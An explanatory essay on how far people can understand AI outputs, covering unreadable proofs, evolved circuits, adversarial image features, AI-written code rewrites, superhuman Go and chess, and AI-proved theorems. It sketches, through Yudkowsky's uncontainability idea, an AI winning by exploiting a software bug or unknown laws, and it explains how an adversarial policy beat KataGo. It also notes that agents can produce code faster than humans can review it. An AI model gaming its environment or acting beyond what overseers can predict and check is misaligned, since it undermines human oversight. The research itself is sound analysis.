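Mathematicians understand the overall argument quite well. There are a million cases, and each leads to a contradiction. But they don't know why all million should fail. If 250,000 people divided up the proof, they could read all of it in a year, but none of them would be able to explain the theorem any better.

People might be able to understand a shorter proof. The exact number 7,825 could easily have no simple explanation, because it depends on the details of thousands of triples. But the statement that every coloring eventually fails is weaker, and it might follow from a general idea that doesn't show where the failure occurs. No one has found such a proof or shown that none exists. If an AI delivers a 200-terabyte proof that no one can read, that is therefore only weak evidence that the theorem has no readable proof.

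### Designs that do not come apart

People usually understand a machine by finding out what each part does. This works for a car because engineers designed it as separate components, partly so they could think about the brakes without thinking about the radio. A program that improves a design by testing only the performance of the whole may not produce parts that people can understand separately.

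In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip whose connections can be rearranged by software. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. Thompson did not give it a clock, which a human designer would normally use to measure time. He started with 50 random arrangements, scored each one on the physical chip, and bred the next generation from the better ones with some random changes. After a few thousand generations, which took two or three weeks, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

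Each arrangement consisted of 1,800 bits, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possibilities. In 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, Thompson tested at most 250,000 of them. Manheim's argument about exhaustive search does not apply here, since Thompson's search covered almost none of the possible circuits and still produced one that was extremely hard to explain.

The circuit occupied a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, and Thompson could disable many of its cells without harming performance. Disabling certain other cells made the circuit work less well, even though they had no wired path to the output. They may have affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and the same arrangement worked less well in a different part of the chip. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the circuit extensively but could explain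 only some of its behavior.

The circuit was hard to understand even though its whole design would fit on a page. Engineers normally treat the cells of such a chip as switches that are either on or off, but this circuit relied on physical effects which that description leaves out. Thompson later bred circuits on several chips at different temperatures, so that designs relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. People can therefore avoid some kinds of strange designs by changing what they select for, without first understanding those designs.

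The electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University led a more recent project on chips for wireless communication. These chips contain small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually pick a familiar shape for these structures and adjust its dimensions. Sengupta's team used inverse design, which means specifying the desired behavior and having a program search for a shape that produces it. They divided the area into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect a signal. The network was much faster than a full simulation, so the program could find a design in minutes. The team designed broadband amplifiers and other circuits this way.

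The patterns look random. Sengupta has said that humans cannot really understand them, though the patterns can work better than conventional shapes. But the physics involved is over a century old, and an engineer can calculate how a signal spreads through any of these patterns. The engineer cannot, however, point to a square and say what it is for. Most of the squares may have no purpose of their own, because each affects the signal in combination with many others.

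Physicists have had more luck with detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors send laser light down arms several kilometers long and compare the returning beams. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Mario Krenn and colleagues began with a very flexible layout of lasers, mirrors and other standard components. A program then adjusted the layout to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible. Its best designs, which have been simulated but not built, would detect some events across a volume of the universe up to 50 times larger than the best human designs could under the same constraints, which means seeing a little under four times as far.

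Krenn and colleagues published 50 designs, explaining the ideas behind some and leaving others for physicists to work out. Rana Adhikari, a member of the team, described an earlier puzzle to Quanta Magazine in 2025. The program had added a three-kilometer ring where light circulated before leaving the detector. After months of work, the researchers concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

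The difference between the detectors and the wireless chips probably comes largely from their components. A mirror has a known function, so a physicist can remove it from the simulation and see which kind of noise gets worse. Removing one square of metal from a chip changes everything slightly. People who want to learn from an AI's designs may do better to give it components they already understand, even if the resulting arrangement is very strange.

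### Patterns that people do not see

Someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a neural network that classifies images will confidently label it a cat. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these errors, which many used to regard as simple malfunctions, happen because the networks pick up real patterns that people do not use.

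Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. With two classes, the label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but is not robustly useful.

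To show that such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images with labels that look wrong to people. They took a photograph of a dog, for instance, changed it imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for a collection of photographs, picking the new labels at random, and trained the new network only on these. When they tested it on normal photographs with ten possible labels, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible dogs could not have taught it what cats look like, so it must have learned from the changes that people could not see.

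Gwern used these features as an example of structure that people can detect without perceiving it. If researchers erase the patterns and the network's accuracy drops, the patterns must have carried information. This is good evidence that networks use something people overlook, but later papers differ on how alien it is.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A whisker is a useful clue but covers few pixels, so an adversary can easily tamper with it. On this account, people could understand many of the features once someone pointed them out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the features helped much less when networks learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images instead of predicting labels.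 The features may therefore be more like shortcuts that suit one training method than deep facts about cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", do not use these features at all and seem to be blind spots of one particular network.

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". It is questionable whether brittleness makes something incomprehensible. A bank account number is brittle, because changing one digit can send the money to someone else, but it is easy to understand. People can also understand patterns they cannot see. They cannot see infrared light, but they understand it well because instruments turn it into pictures and numbers.

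Better instruments should also help with unfamiliar features, as long as each feature is something people can recognize and name, like a whisker. If a feature is a weighted sum of thousands of faint correlations between pixels, a tool could display it accurately and people would still have no name for it. They would be in the same position as an engineer looking at one of Sengupta's grids.

### Laws the reader does not know

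Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to argue that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, often uses the example of sending plans for an air conditioner to the 11th century. Skilled metalworkers could in principle build the machine from the plans, but they would be astonished when cold air came out, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. An air conditioner compresses a refrigerant gas, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. When the refrigerant expands, it becomes cold enough to cool the room.

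Yudkowsky calls this situation strong cognitive uncontainability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website that explains AI alignment and mathematics, says it occurs when an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognize in advance as successful. For example, people in the 11th century could appreciate the idea of cooling a house by running cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a better idea unless someone explained it or switched the machine on.

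A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, says that the best modern solutions to most real-world problems would arguably have been unverifiable in the 10th century. It adds that uncontainability depends on the domain. No intelligence can surprise a careful player at tic-tac-toe, as long as it sticks to the game and has no human opponent to manipulate. Those conditions matter because real games take place in the real world. Gwern made a similar point about chess, which in practice always runs on particular software. A program might move its pieces back and forth, trigger a bug in the software, and win before its opponent had moved a pawn. Someone who knew only the rules of chess would not understand what had happened.

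The air conditioner is a convincing example of a plan that people could not recognize in advance. But the metalworkers, like the 16th-century visitor to a nuclear plant, only need teaching, and a pump that gets warm as it compresses air would show them the most important fact. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with predicting and containing an AI, and an explanation given after the machine is running may come too late for that.

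Physicists today know the laws governing ordinary matter far better than anyone did in the 11th century, so a household device based on an entirely new law seems fairly unlikely. Cells, materials and human societies leave more room for such surprises. People know the basic physics of a cell, but an AI could discover thousands of regularities in how its molecules interact that nobody has noticed. Although a single new law is easy to teach, thousands of small regularities might take a student a decade to learn because the explanation would be so long.

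### More code than anyone can read

An output can also outrun human understanding when nothing in it is difficult. Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year.

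Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. A careful reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need more than two and a half hours to read one minute of that output. The final change added just over a million lines, which would take the same reviewer about a year to read full-time.

Sumner relied on other checks. When one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Bun also already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. Sumner read much of the code alongside the Zig original, but spent most of the time watching the process and correcting the instructions when the same kind of mistake kept appearing. He merged the new version once it passed every test on every platform.

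The rewrite introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most involved code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line did necessary work while checking that a result was correct. Rust drops that kind of check from the finished program, so it dropped the work too. A programmer comparing the two lines could easily have thought they did the same thing.

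According to Sumner, the team can still maintain Bun because the translation was deliberately mechanical. The new files closely follow the old ones, so anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code. This result is reassuring, but it depends largely on people who had spent years getting to know the original and so didn't have to understand a million new lines from scratch.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, did a similar rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) wrote that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review). The batches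 averaged over 6,000 lines, so a reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 12 hours for each.

According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the AI for GitHub's project cost around $120,000, and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. The article argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behavior. New software is harder because people often discover what they want only by trial and error. There is also no old version to compare it with, and nobody who already understands it.

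People can understand nearly any part of such a program if they take the time, but AI agents can add code faster than people can read it. If the agents add 10,000 lines a week and the team reads 4,000, the unread portion grows by 6,000 lines a week, however clear the code is. Another AI could summarize the unread part, and often that would be enough, but the team would have to trust that the summary matched the code. The team could also restore comprehension by asking for less code or merging only what someone has read, but either choice would sacrifice most of the speed.

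### What teaching and better tools can undo

Teaching helps most when people can't understand an AI's product because it depends on laws they don't know. If the AI or anyone else can state those laws, students can learn them, and the next generation may find them obvious. Anyone with enough time can also understand a large amount of ordinary code, and better tools for searching and summarizing can help them spend that time on the parts that matter. But a team cannot understand all of its code this way when new code keeps arriving faster than its members can read it.

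Neither teaching nor tools can help people understand a true brute fact. A course on the 262-move win could explain how the program found it and why the table is correct, but if there is no shorter reason for the moves, the course could not explain the moves themselves.

People may or may not come to understand long proofs, designs without separate parts and unfamiliar image features. Studying them helps when the output rests on a simpler idea, as with the ring in the gravitational-wave detector. When it doesn't, researchers can spend years on an output and learn only that it works. Before giving up, they can remove components one at a time, ask the AI for a shorter version, or look for a rule that predicts what happens in new cases.

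People could also demand understandable outputs from the start. Engineers could require an AI to build only from standard shapes, for example, and mathematicians could ask it for short proofs. They would understand more of the results, but the engineers might lose some of the performance that made the AI's designs attractive, and the mathematicians might have to wait longer for a proof.

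## What have people learned from superhuman play in chess and Go?

Chess players have had superhuman programs since the late 1990s, and Go players since 2016. Few other professionals have spent as long with machines that do their work better than they do. Both games also have complete records of what people played before and after the programs arrived.

### How the programs choose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory and can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, so no program can examine every continuation.

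Google DeepMind built AlphaGo with two neural networks that narrow its search for a move. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo looks ahead along a promising line of play until it reaches a position it has not examined, gets an estimate from the value network, and uses it to update its assessment of every move along the line. It repeats this many thousands of times and plays the move that then looks strongest.

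AlphaGo's networks learned first from expert human games and then from games the program played against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. It learns to predict which moves its own search will select, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Neither program explains its moves in words, so anyone trying to understand a move has only move probabilities, an estimate of who is winning, and a large tree of continuations.

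### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge. *Move 37*, a web page about the game, gives the traditional objection that a stone so high up leaves the opponent too much territory underneath. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating live, thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play such a move.

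AlphaGo's policy network had been trained on human games, so its probabilities also roughly predicted what a human would play. According to Google Arts & Culture, it estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose this move. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search found good results for the lines that began with it.

That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, and Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* reports that the forecast for that move was also one in 10,000. Move 78 was not beyond human understanding, since a human found it.

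Players now usually explain move 37 as a trade: White gets territory along the side, and Black gets influence over the center. This explanation uses ordinary Go terms and a student can learn it in a minute, but it would fit many bad moves on the fifth line equally well because it leaves out why the trade was worth making in this position. In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant describes commentators first calling the move a "misclick" and then grudgingly accepting it, and doubts that anyone in the room understood it. The experts' rules of thumb had stopped working, and no stronger player was present to correct them.

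Later analysis supports AlphaGo's choice of move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a free program that works much like AlphaZero, would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. But the move may not have decided the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues used KataGo to track AlphaGo's winning chances and found the biggest jump at move 50. Lee played that move, so the jump probably reflects a mistake. This does not count against move 37, because KataGo's estimate already assumes good play from both sides and even a brilliant move barely raises it.

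### Did Go players improve?

One famous move is weak evidence of whether players learned anything general. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It considered only the first 60 moves of each game.

Every move's quality score comes from KataGo. For each position, the program chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The score is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 97%.

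Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by the move at which it first differed from every earlier game in the database. A game that did so at move 8 counts as more novel than one that did so at move 15.

The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Games also began to leave known sequences earlier. After the programs arrived, the quality of ordinary moves rose by about 0.6 percentage points, and that of novel moves by about 1.1. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates even the smaller gain would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who had not improved. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse.

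Go players might just have memorized what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still improved. They also looked at later moves, because 99% of games are historically unique by move 21 and nobody can memorize an answer to a position that has never occurred. The quality of these moves rose too, at least up to move 50. It also rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. They then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that human moves copied from those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

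These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorized whole openings, but players may still have memorized local sequences, which recur in the corners of many games that are otherwise different. A professional could learn from a program that a certain exchange is good, use it in hundreds of new positions and play better, without knowing why it is good. Better play would then show that the professional can reuse the program's ideas, which is part of comprehension, but not that they can explain them.

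Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect on openings. He examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mostly looking at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change was back to its pre-AlphaGo level. No major new families of openings appeared. Young Japanese professionals changed opening play far more in the early 1930s, without help from computers.

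The two studies are compatible, because players can open in familiar ways and still leave known sequences sooner. Beheim's result also suggests that human opening theory was less wrong than some players feared in 2016. If the strongest programs had used principles completely foreign to people, they would probably have overturned more of it.

Cerioli and colleagues also studied the middle game. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. From these links they calculated a single number they call strategic tension. When it is high, a player cannot settle one part of the board without affecting several others.

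Professional Go games since 2016 have had more tension than earlier ones, and their tension is now close to that of games between strong programs. The increase began around 2008, when programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause. Tension also doesn't measure skill, since beginners produce even more of it by crowding their stones into local fights. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while the programs' rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter the complicated positions that programs handle well, but they still make more mistakes in them than the programs do.

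### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers have also looked inside chess programs to study more directly what they have learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another chess network and detected concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, and they may also just drop information that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move.

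In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts that people lack and teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve new problems.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, *v*. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results to get a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

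To find these lists, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it rated lower. They looked for a *v*, consisting mostly of zeros, that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ from the other one. If a plan worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Having mostly zeros keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. They also chose starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve things the program had learned late in its training.

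This produced many candidates, including some that were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than one in five of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

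Next, they tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and, separately, from patterns in grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately, which eliminated 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. "Novel" here means that the pattern is less well represented in a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might still have thought of it.

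The four human students were among the world's best players, and all had held world championship titles. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, although Schut and colleagues do not link the scores to names. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without a verbal description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

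| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

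This is quite easy to follow once someone points it out. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. So the grandmaster could perhaps apply the concept, and the researchers could explain individual examples, but nobody could say exactly what the concept was.

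The study is encouraging but weak evidence that people can learn such concepts. It had only four participants, one of whom solved just one more puzzle than before. It had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced do that anyway. They could have tested this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They made that comparison with the computer students and found that unrelated positions also helped somewhat.

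The study also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the teachability test limited the grandmasters to concepts that another program had picked up from a few examples. Many of the rejected concepts were probably worthless, but some may have been useful and hard to teach.

Language models might make better teachers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach someone a superhuman chess concept through conversation, with examples and quizzes that expose gaps in their understanding. The student would then be tested on predicting where the concept applies in new positions. This is closer to comprehension than matching AlphaZero's move, which a player can do for the wrong reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes AI researcher Marc Lanctot's recollections of the AlphaGo matches, also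 expresses hope that people will learn faster now that models can justify their actions in English. But a justification helps only if it is correct, and a language model that writes fluently about chess may still explain AlphaZero's move incorrectly.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

People can be badly wrong when they assume, as they tend to, that a much stronger player has a deep reason for a baffling move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but loses to human amateurs.

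The program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture. More search helps only partly. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour.

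Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the strategy by studying records of these games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

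Amateurs know to check whether a large group is about to run out of empty points. KataGo is far better than any human at ordinary positions, but whatever it learned about group safety seems to fail when a group forms a ring. Its developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attack almost completely. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further, and it used a variation of the attack to win 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo.

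A spectator who remembered move 37 might have assumed that KataGo left its endangered ring of stones undefended for a reason nobody else could see. But this was a real mistake, unlike move 37, which some professionals wrongly suspected of being one in 2016. A program's record of winning is good evidence that its next move is good, but it does not guarantee that a strange move has a sound reason for people to understand.

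The attack is also one of the clearest cases of people learning from a machine. A program discovered the strategy. People can explain it in two sentences, reuse it against other programs and predict roughly when it will work, which they cannot yet do for most of AlphaZero's concepts.

### Why games may flatter human comprehension

Games are an unusually easy place to learn from a superhuman system. The rules are short and never change, so AlphaZero cannot win by using a law of nature unknown to its opponents. Its outputs are also short, since a move takes a few characters to write and a whole game fits on a page.

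Players also get quick, clear answers. Someone who wonders why the obvious move is worse can play it against the program, see what happens, then go back and try something else. They can do this hundreds of times in an evening. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because an idea's usefulness is easier to measure there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Their students had also spent their lives studying the game, and could pick up a new idea from examples without new vocabulary.

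Even so, some of the best players in the world had to work hard to get about half the puzzles right, and no one has yet explained the longest wins in the endgame tables. A biologist who wants to know why an AI's drug works better than the obvious alternative may have to run a trial that takes years, and if the alternative fails, the trial may not show why.

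## What happened when AI proved theorems that no person had read?

A mathematical proof is much harder to test than a move in a game. It can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader who doubts a single step may need weeks to check it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to prove important theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts, including solutions to several well-known open problems. In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) counted 372 results in 719 PDF files. Huiberts suspects that an internal OpenAI model produced them at the press of a button, and calls the files "exhaust fumes" from the company's tests of that model.

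Mathematicians complained that many of the papers were close to unreadable. Huiberts says that the proofs are extremely hard to follow and fail to credit earlier ideas, and that OpenAI left out code it had promised. She also says that some errors are serious enough to justify a retraction. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) also found the papers hard to understand and short of citations. They set up a website where anyone from students to professors can help rewrite the papers. The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the release itself in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), arguing that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that an advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

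Huiberts thinks the papers are unreadable because they are badly written, not because the mathematics is too deep for people. Anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did and which steps are new, and journals routinely send back papers that fail to do this. She also thinks experts would soon have found similar results. Some ChatGPT users had already found similar results and were writing them up properly.

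If she is right, those results at least were within human reach. This fits Letovsky's point that a proof can be unreadable simply because nobody gave it good definitions. But it doesn't settle the question for all 372, because a badly written paper can contain a deep argument or a shallow one, and readers may not know which until someone rewrites it.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The most famous AI proof of the year raised the same question on a much larger scale. The proof concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any limit. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. Up to a trillion, it is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

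Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

If *s* is an ordinary number, this sum has a finite value only when *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians can extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and *a* is the "real part". The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of them, all with real part ½, but no list can include them all because there are infinitely many.

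Each zero adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part *β*, its wave grows roughly like *x* to the power *β*, where *x* is the limit of the count. A single zero with real part 0.6 would therefore eventually make the error much larger than the square root of *x*.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same statement about a family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to help count primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

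### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved both hypotheses. He published no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines. Fukui, a psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, reports that several independent programs accepted the proof within a day.

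Alpöge never published a written version of the proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and that posting an enormous, unreadable document would have been inappropriate. He had generated such a document for his own amusement, and joked that its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. The document ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that *Riemann und die Maschine* (Aigner, 2026) gave as the length of the proof. A figure of 60,000 pages has also circulated. Neither figure describes a text that people can read, so the line count of the Lean archive is a better measure of what he released.

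Reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 47,000 hours, or almost 24 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Understanding a difficult line would take far longer than ten seconds.

These numbers make the proof sound harder to understand than it is. In September 2026 Claude also completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which according to Fukui took more than 13 million lines. Yet mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since 1995, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published it in two papers totaling 129 pages. Those papers rely on a lot of earlier mathematics that specialists already know but a Lean proof has to spell out. Much of the Riemann archive is presumably familiar mathematics too.

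### The idea

Alpöge's approach goes back to a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. André Weil proved the Riemann hypothesis for that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method.

Stepanov wanted to show that an equation does not have too many solutions. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and equals zero there *m* times over, in the way that (*t* − 3)² has a double zero at *t* = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repetitions. If the equation has *N* solutions, then

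*mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* ≤ *d*/*m*.

A larger *m* therefore gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions, as long as *d* does not grow too quickly.

Repeated zeros are closely tied to derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so it was unclear what could play the role of *m* in the original problem. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which are a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They chained many lifts together, and each lift takes the place of one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* lifts. Fukui notes that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing this length.

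Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how the chain limits the error in a weighted count of primes. Let *R* be that error, suitably scaled, and let *m* be the number of lifts. The proof constructs a collection of functions and calculates a determinant, which measures the volume they span. It then estimates the logarithm of this volume in two ways. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the logarithm is at least *A* − *E* and at most *A* − *mR* + *E*, where *A* is a large term that appears in both estimates and *E* stands for smaller errors. Therefore

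*A* − *E* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *E*, so *R* ≤ 2*E*/*m*.

The large term cancels, and what remains looks much like Stepanov's inequality. When *m* is about √*x*, the upper limit on *R* is as strong as the Riemann hypothesis requires. An upper limit is enough because a zero in the wrong place would add a large wave to the error, and that wave would have to swing up as well as down.

Even from this sketch, a reader can predict what some changes would do. If the chain had only about *x*^(1/3) lifts and the other errors stayed the same, the argument would still allow zeros with real parts up to ⅔. If the chain were much longer than √*x*, *E* would have to grow, because otherwise the argument would rule out the zeros with real part ½, which do exist.

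The sketch leaves out nearly all the work, which is proving the two estimates and showing that *E* is small. In Liu's version, deriving the hypothesis from the limit on *R* takes about seven pages. Proving the limit takes about 600 pages, plus about 60 pages of appendices, and uses several large branches of modern number theory.

Alpöge had a way to combine two ideas in a toy problem, and he steered the work towards a similar setting in the real problem. He says Claude then went far ahead of him. Much of the argument involves functions with large groups of symmetries, a subject he says he has little mastery of. After about six weeks of work, he could explain the proof's strategy but not many of its details.

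### Two weeks of digestion

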